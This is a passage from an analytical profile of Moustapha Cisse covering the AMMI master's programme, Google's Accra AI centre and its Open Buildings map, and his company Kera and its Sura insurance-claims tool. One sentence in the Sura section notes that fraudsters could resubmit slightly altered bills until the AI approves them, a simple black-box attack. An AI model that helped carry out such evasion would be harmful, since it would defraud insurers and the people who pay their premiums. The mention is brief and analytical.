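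Students pay nothing for tuition, accommodation or living expenses. The course takes about ten months, and visiting researchers teach it in blocks of a few weeks. MacKay reported in *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence is closing an African tech gap* that Marc Deisenroth, a lecturer at Imperial College London, went to AIMS on secondment for the launch. Students also do group projects. AMMI pairs them with senior researchers as mentors, and the AMMI students mentor others at their former universities.

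Some of the lecturers had worked with Cisse at FAIR. Laurens van der Maaten, who co-authored the input-transformation defence, and Natalia Neverova, who co-authored Houdini, taught computer vision in the class that Mabiala (2025) describes in *Resident tutor fellowship at AIMS Senegal*.

AMMI moved to Ghana for 2019–20 and has been in Senegal since January 2021. AIMS Senegal's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2023) gives the size of the first two classes there. Jérémie Mabiala, who was a student and then a tutor, covers later classes in his accounts, the first of which is *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship* (2024).

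| Class | Country | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Rwanda | 31 |
| 2021 | Senegal | 39 |
| 2021–22 | Senegal | 35 |
| 2024 | Senegal | 15 |
| 2025 | Senegal | about 15 |

Recent classes are less than half the size of those in 2021 and 2022. AMMI reports an acceptance rate of 6% and a graduation rate of 91%.

The published totals conflict. AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* (2021) reports close to 200 graduates by August 2021, but Brand Spur's *AIMS partners with Google to pursue joint research interests* (2022) reports "over 100" students trained by June 2022. The lower figure fits the intakes better. The class that began in January 2021 could hardly have finished by August, so reaching 200 would require about 170 graduates from the single year in Ghana.

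In August 2026, AIMS Senegal still described Cisse as AMMI's founder and director. AIMS now has a second AI master's degree, in South Africa, which applies AI to the sciences. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, provided $4.5 million to launch it in 2023, according to *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges* (2024). The program offered 40 scholarships for September 2026, according to fundsforNGOs, more than twice the number of students in AMMI's recent classes.

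### Do the sponsors gain the talent?

Facebook and Google compete for machine-learning researchers, so a degree they fund may help them recruit or prepare people to emigrate. Facebook openly described the money as part of its commitment to "a more diverse talent pipeline" and hoped that graduates would pursue doctorates or join laboratories "in Africa and beyond".

Gershgorn (2019) reported in *Africa Is Building an A.I. Industry That Doesn't Look Like Silicon Valley* that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies gave the Indaba around $300,000, while its organisers insisted on building a distinct field of their own. Fourie-Basson (2018) reported in *Africa needs fundamental research in machine learning* that Nando de Freitas, a South African scientist at DeepMind, argued at the 2018 Indaba that Africa needed fundamental research if it wanted control over the big ideas. On that view,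 it matters whether graduates set research agendas or only apply other people's models.

Cisse answered that Africans first need the skills, so that "they own the transformation of the continent", as he put it in MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa*. AMMI's courses lend this some support because they cover general subjects, such as computer vision and kernel methods, which graduates can use with any employer or in their own company. But he also proposed institutes to retain talent, which implies that training alone may not keep people in Africa. He did not regard foreign laboratories as a loss. In the essay, he gave Canada as a model partly because the major technology companies had opened centres in Montreal.

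The graduate data are only a partial answer to the objection. Nakiyingi, in *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS)*, reports that 81% of AMMI graduates had moved into employment by December 2022, the highest share of any AIMS master's programme. Among employed AIMS alumni from all programmes, 78% worked in Africa. AIMS Rwanda (2021) had earlier reported that 67% of the Rwandan centre's alumni remained on the continent.

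Most AIMS graduates have therefore stayed in Africa, but the share could be lower for AMMI, because machine-learning specialists have many openings abroad. *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students* (Gormely, 2020) pictures five African interns at a research institute in Toronto, including Fadel Thior from AMMI's first class. An internship is temporary, but it can lead to a doctorate or a job overseas. The 78% also includes anyone who works in Africa for a foreign company, so it doesn't show whether the sponsors gain the talent.

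### Google's AI centre in Accra

In *Google AI in Ghana*, Dean and Cisse (2018) announced the centre in June 2018 and said it would do basic research as well as work on health care, agriculture and education. Cisse wrote in his essay that he expected to open it that autumn, but it officially opened in April 2019 (Mensah, 2019, *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana*). According to Financial Afrik, Cisse began with about ten researchers from countries such as Israel, the United States and Canada, and said that Google was training many people in Ghana who would join them. He still led the centre in July 2022 but left later that year.

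The best-documented project from his time there is a map of Africa's buildings. Planners and aid agencies can use building outlines to estimate population where censuses are rare. Earlier research had concentrated on a few places. One leading collection of labelled satellite images covered six cities, and only Khartoum was in Africa. Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) set out to cover the whole continent in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*. Cisse was a co-author, as was Abigail Annkah, an AMMI graduate from Rwanda who had joined Google as an AI resident. Both sides of the argument over funding could cite her career, since she worked on an African problem for one of the programme's sponsors.

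The researchers trained a network on 99,902 satellite images in which people had outlined 1.67 million buildings. Each pixel covered 50 centimetres on the ground, so a small building could be only six pixels across. For every pixel, the network estimates how likely it is to belong to a building. A program then keeps the pixels that score above a threshold and treats each connected patch as one building. Neighbouring buildings can easily merge into a single patch, so the researchers gave extra weight to pixels near building edges during training.

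The labelling rules had to suit African settlements. A round thatched roof can look like a tree from above, so labellers looked for paths, clearings and shadows around it. Where they could not tell crowded buildings apart, they used a separate "dense building" class. The researchers tested the network on 1,920 images from 47 areas, including informal settlements and refugee facilities.

They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more buildings with fewer false alarms. Mixup, the training method that Cisse had helped to develop at FAIR, raised the score by 0.12. Self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on unlabelled images, added 0.06. Wrong labels mattered, as they had on ImageNet. Concentrating training on the hardest examples, which often improves networks, made the results worse, apparently because some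 of those examples were mislabelled.

Google published the result as Open Buildings, a free dataset that began with 516 million buildings in Africa. Walcott-Bryant and Matias (2025) report in *5 ways we're bringing AI innovations to people across Africa* that by July 2025 it covered 1.8 billion buildings across the global South, and that Rwanda's health ministry had used it to decide where to put health facilities. Researchers outside Google also use the dataset. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping framework for Nigeria, uses it to count the buildings in each square kilometre of the country and finds at least one building in about 63% of the squares.

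Open Buildings is the strongest evidence for Cisse's claim that a laboratory in Africa would work on neglected problems, and because it is free, it benefits many people outside Google. Google benefits too. Diack, a programme manager in Accra, describes the mapping work as a way to improve maps in Africa and elsewhere. Google also still decides which projects to pay for.

Aisha Walcott-Bryant now heads Google Research Africa, which has teams in Accra and Nairobi. In March 2025 they helped bring short-term rain forecasts to Google Search across the continent. The forecasts cover the next 12 hours, update every 15 minutes and are specific to within 5 kilometres. Google's global flood model gives up to seven days' warning of river floods in areas of 41 African countries where 460 million people live. In Ghana, Google tested an AI system for assessing students' answers with 3,500 pupils in seven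 schools, then began a second trial with 5,000 pupils in 13. These figures measure the projects' reach, but not how accurate the forecasts are or how much the pupils learned.

In July 2025 Google also announced an AI community centre in Accra and $37 million in cumulative funding for African AI. Of this, $25 million was for work on food security, including tools to forecast hunger, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*.

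## Health care and the question of who benefits from AI (2022–2026)

At Google, Cisse had depended on a foreign company's choice of projects. He left in September 2022, according to Tech In Africa's *Moustapha Cissé Pioneering AI for African Progress*, and turned to his own health-technology company in Dakar.

### Kera Health Platforms

Cisse traces the company to an illness in 2004, when he was 19. He was misdiagnosed, and the treatment was slowly killing him until doctors found the real cause. He told the story in *Interview with Moustapha Cissé* (2024), published by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. IFC has backed Kera since 2023.

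Cisse co-founded Kera Health Platforms with Papa Sow, who had run the mobile operator MTN in Guinea, and Hosam Mattar, previously the insurer AXA's chief medical officer in Africa. allAfrica dates the founding to 2023, while *In Senegal, Kera Health Connects Patients to Healthcare Providers* (Quenum, 2025) gives 2022.

While building the platform, Kera's team spent hundreds of hours interviewing doctors, pharmacists, policymakers and insurers. Most of them worked by hand and apart from one another. Doctors wrote prescriptions on paper and patients carried them to pharmacists, but nobody checked them for allergies or bad interactions with other medicines.

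The platform joins these separate records in one interface for authorised professionals. It includes electronic health records, laboratory results, pharmacy data and health insurance products (IFC, 2023). If a hospital records that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a year later another clinic prescribes amoxicillin, a drug of the same family, a pharmacist with only the paper prescription has no warning. If both institutions use a shared record, software can compare the two entries and flag the allergy before the patient takes the drug.

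Such a check works only if both institutions have joined. If a fifth of health facilities use the platform, two picked at random have about a 4% chance of both using it. If four fifths use it, the chance is 64%. Kera therefore needs wide membership before patients get much of the benefit.

The company began with medical records and remote consultations. In September 2023, IFC agreed to help it assess whether the product was feasible and met customers' needs, according to IFC's *Summary of Collaboration or Co-Development Project* (2023). The company's best-known product, an insurance tool called Sura, followed a year later.

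### How Sura handles an insurance claim

Health facilities in Senegal sometimes wait months for insurers to reimburse them. Kera launched Sura in September 2024 to speed this up. Leral.net's *Moustapha Cissé* (2026), which draws on earlier Senegalese reports, describes the process in outline:

1. A claim comes in, usually through the messaging service WhatsApp.
2. The AI analyses the file, which Cisse says can take about 30 seconds in some cases.
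3. If the AI flags the claim, a person examines it. According to the company, the AI never rejects a claim on its own.

Kera's other data would let the software check, for example, whether a bill matches a prescription and whether the patient's policy covers the treatment. Leral.net does not say which checks Sura makes or what causes it to flag a claim.

The third step protects patients from an automated refusal. If the AI wrongly flags a valid claim, the clinic waits longer, but a person can correct the mistake. A wrong approval is harder to catch, because the human review covers only flagged claims. The insurer then pays a claim it should have rejected, and may have to raise its prices. People who submit false claims could also change a rejected bill slightly and resend it until the AI accepts it, which would be a simple black-box attack of the kind Cisse studied at FAIR.

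### How much faster are claims?

AIMS Senegal said in August 2026 that Sura had cut approval times from 120 days to 30 seconds. It gave no data, and it has an interest in the claim because Cisse directs its master's programme. According to Leral.net, Cisse himself claimed the 30-second time only for some files.

The comparison may also mix two measurements. The 30 seconds is how long the AI takes to analyse a file, while the months of waiting last until the facility is paid. The average processing time depends almost entirely on the claims that staff review. If the AI approves 90% of claims in 30 seconds and staff take five days over each of the others, the average is half a day. If the AI flags 40% for review, the average rises to two days, which is still far less than 120 days but much more than 30 seconds.

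Neither source gives an error rate. Cisse says that several tens of thousands of people are covered, and that Sura reached Côte d'Ivoire in 2026 and may enter a third African country within months. Even 90,000 people would be only about 0.5% of Senegal's roughly 18 million people. Leral.net's editors wrote that judging Sura's real impact would require the number of insured people, the payment times that facilities have observed, and the opinions of insurers and health facilities.

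### Investment and recognition

In June 2025, IFC proposed to buy a stake in Kera for up to $10 million, according to Launch Base Africa's *Ex-Google, AXA and MTN Execs Land $10M from IFC*. The money would help fund Kera's seed round, an early stage of fundraising, after a first round from individual investors and venture capital funds. Kera planned to expand across the West African Economic and Monetary Union, a group of eight countries that share a currency, and to offer insurance to informal workers and others with poor access to care. IFC also promised to help Kera meet international corporate governance standards.

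The $10 million figure was a maximum, although Quenum reported it as a completed round. IFC (2025) confirmed in December that it had taken a stake in Kera but did not give the amount. The investment shows that an experienced investor found the business plausible. It also gives IFC, which published the fullest interview with Cisse about Kera, a financial interest in the company's success.

TIME included Cisse in its list of influential people in AI, published on 27 August 2026, with a profile by Steve Friess. His category also includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Leral.net's editors cautioned that a ranking measures a person's visibility rather than a company's results.

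### Why Cisse thinks health care needs AI

Cisse made his case for AI in medicine in the IFC interview of 7 May 2024. The United States and France have more than 200 doctors for every 100,000 people, he said, while Senegal has around 10. Africa's population will double in 25 years, so the number of doctors has to grow faster than the number of patients. He concluded that there is "no conventional way of improving the doctor-to-patient ratio".

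His figures support a weaker conclusion. With 10 doctors per 100,000 people, a country of 18 million has 1,800 doctors. If its population doubles, it needs 3,600 to keep the same ratio and 72,000 to reach 200 per 100,000. That fortyfold increase over 25 years would require growth of about 16% a year, which would be extremely hard to achieve. Doubling the ratio to 20 would take 7,200 doctors, or growth of 5.7% a year. Training can therefore improve the ratio, although it is very unlikely to bring Senegal level with France within a generation. The task is somewhat easier under the United Nations' 2024 projections, in which Africa's population grows by a little over 60% by 2050.

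AI could help with the remaining shortage if it let each doctor care for more people. For example, Cisse said software can predict which patients are likely to develop a disease, so that doctors can treat them earlier and often at lower cost. He said it can also help fit a treatment to the individual and support remote consultations for people who live far from a clinic. He cited no trial or measured result for any of these uses.

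Sura saves time for the people who process claims, and a clinic that receives its money sooner may find it easier to pay staff and buy medicines. But Sura does not diagnose or treat anyone, so even its complete success would not show whether AI can make up for missing doctors.

Cisse also compared health care to banking. He said that twenty years earlier few people in Senegal had a bank account, and now everyone has a digital wallet because mobile money let them skip traditional banks. He expects health care to make a similar leap, partly because African hospitals have no old computer systems that new software must work with. The comparison holds for payments, which are Sura's business and need little more than an amount and two accounts. Medical records are more demanding because somebody has to enter a patient's history correctly before software can use it.

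### Patient data and the price of insurance

"Privacy is at the center of everything we do," Cisse said in the same interview. He explained that many African countries lack a legal framework for data protection, so Kera built its platform to comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which covers medical information in the United States, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He also had a commercial reason, because Kera expects to work in other parts of the world eventually.

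Patients are better off when a company chooses a strict standard over a weak one, but if it adopts a foreign law voluntarily, they do not gain the protection of the foreign regulator that enforces that law. If Kera mishandled the records of someone in Dakar, that person would generally have to rely on Senegal's 2008 data-protection law and the authority that applies it.

Kera's design raises a further privacy question because it connects insurers to the same platform as hospitals and laboratories. Cisse said that AI makes it possible to design a health insurance policy for each individual and price it so that everyone can afford it. These aims can conflict. If one customer is likely to need care costing 20,000 CFA francs a year and another 180,000, an insurer that charges both the same must collect 100,000 from each to cover the bills. If it prices by medical risk instead, the healthy customer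 pays 20,000 and the sick one 180,000.

The prediction that lets a doctor treat someone early could also let an insurer charge that person more. Individual policies can still help poorer customers if they vary in other ways, such as by covering fewer services or allowing small, frequent payments. Cisse did not say in the interview which kind of policy he meant or what medical information insurers may see.

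### Values, risk and regulation

The biography printed with the 2024 interview credits Cisse with starting projects at FAIR on "safer axiological AI systems", his term for AI that starts from values. In August 2026, allAfrica reported that he still defends a values-based approach to AI that serves the population. He also insists that Africa can design its own technology and does not always have to import it.

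Cisse had named fairness, transparency and reliability as prerequisites for such AI, and all three can be applied to Sura. Fairness would mean checking whether the AI flags some groups' valid claims more often than others', much as he and Stock had checked an image classifier for racial bias. Transparency would mean telling a clinic why the AI had flagged its claim. Human review of flagged claims helps with reliability because it can catch valid claims flagged by mistake, but it can't catch invalid claims that the AI fails to flag.

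There is little evidence of how Cisse responds to fears about AI. According to an undated profile in Tech In Africa, he sees AI as a means of advancing Africa and not an impending danger, supports rules that balance innovation and privacy, and believes AI alone will not solve Africa's problems. The profile doesn't quote him or say when he expressed these views, so it is unclear which dangers he had in mind. The 2024 interview does not cover catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

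Cisse's roles in regulation are better documented than his opinions on it. His 2024 biography describes him as an adviser to governments, organisations and start-ups on strategy and regulatory frameworks. allAfrica reports that he is a member of Senegal's national council on digital affairs, the Conseil national du Numérique.

He is more explicit about who should build the technology. He told IFC that innovation "cannot be detached from the environment in which it is built", and that developers from the region are more likely to make something that works there, partly because their own families will use it. He added that many AMMI graduates had come to work at Kera, though he gave no number. Through these hires, the programme's training benefits an African company as well as its American sponsors.

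### Ndiaye Dia on Africa's absence from decisions

Ndiaye Dia, who founded the Institut des algorithmes du Sénégal and helped start the generative AI company Jàngat.ai, has a similar concern but puts more weight on power. In allAfrica's *Un spécialiste alerte sur une Afrique présente dans les usages* (2026), he argued that Africa already takes part in AI as a testing ground, a supplier of data and a market, but has no part in deciding how AI systems work, what values they follow and what they are for. He said AI is arriving in Africa quickly and warned that others could set all the terms and keep the benefits.

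Dia did not mention Cisse, but both want Africans to create technology for their own needs. Dia thinks that writing emails and generating images use only a small part of what AI can do, and compares this to boarding a plane just to look out of the window. He would rather see AI change whole systems, for example by processing administrative files, detecting fraud and giving basic medical advice where there is no doctor. Sura, which uses AI to process insurance claims, is close to what he recommends.

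They differ over what local companies can achieve. Dia thinks Africa is not creating the basic technology, writing the rules that others must follow, or adapting existing technology to local needs. Kera is evidence against him on adaptation, but its record fits his complaint about the other two. Sura reaches most of its users through WhatsApp, which is owned by the American company Meta, called Facebook when Cisse worked there. If Meta changed its prices or conditions, Kera would have to accept them or move its users elsewhere. Kera's privacy standards come from the United States and the European Union.

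Cisse could reply that a small company has to use the tools and laws that exist, and that patients with unpaid claims cannot wait for an African messaging service. In his 2018 essay, he also asked African governments for a shared legal framework, so he does not regard imported rules as sufficient. But an African company that relies on foreign platforms may become more dependent on them as it gains users. To meet Dia's objection, African governments would have to write and enforce rules for foreign suppliers, and African laboratories would have to build some of the underlying technology.
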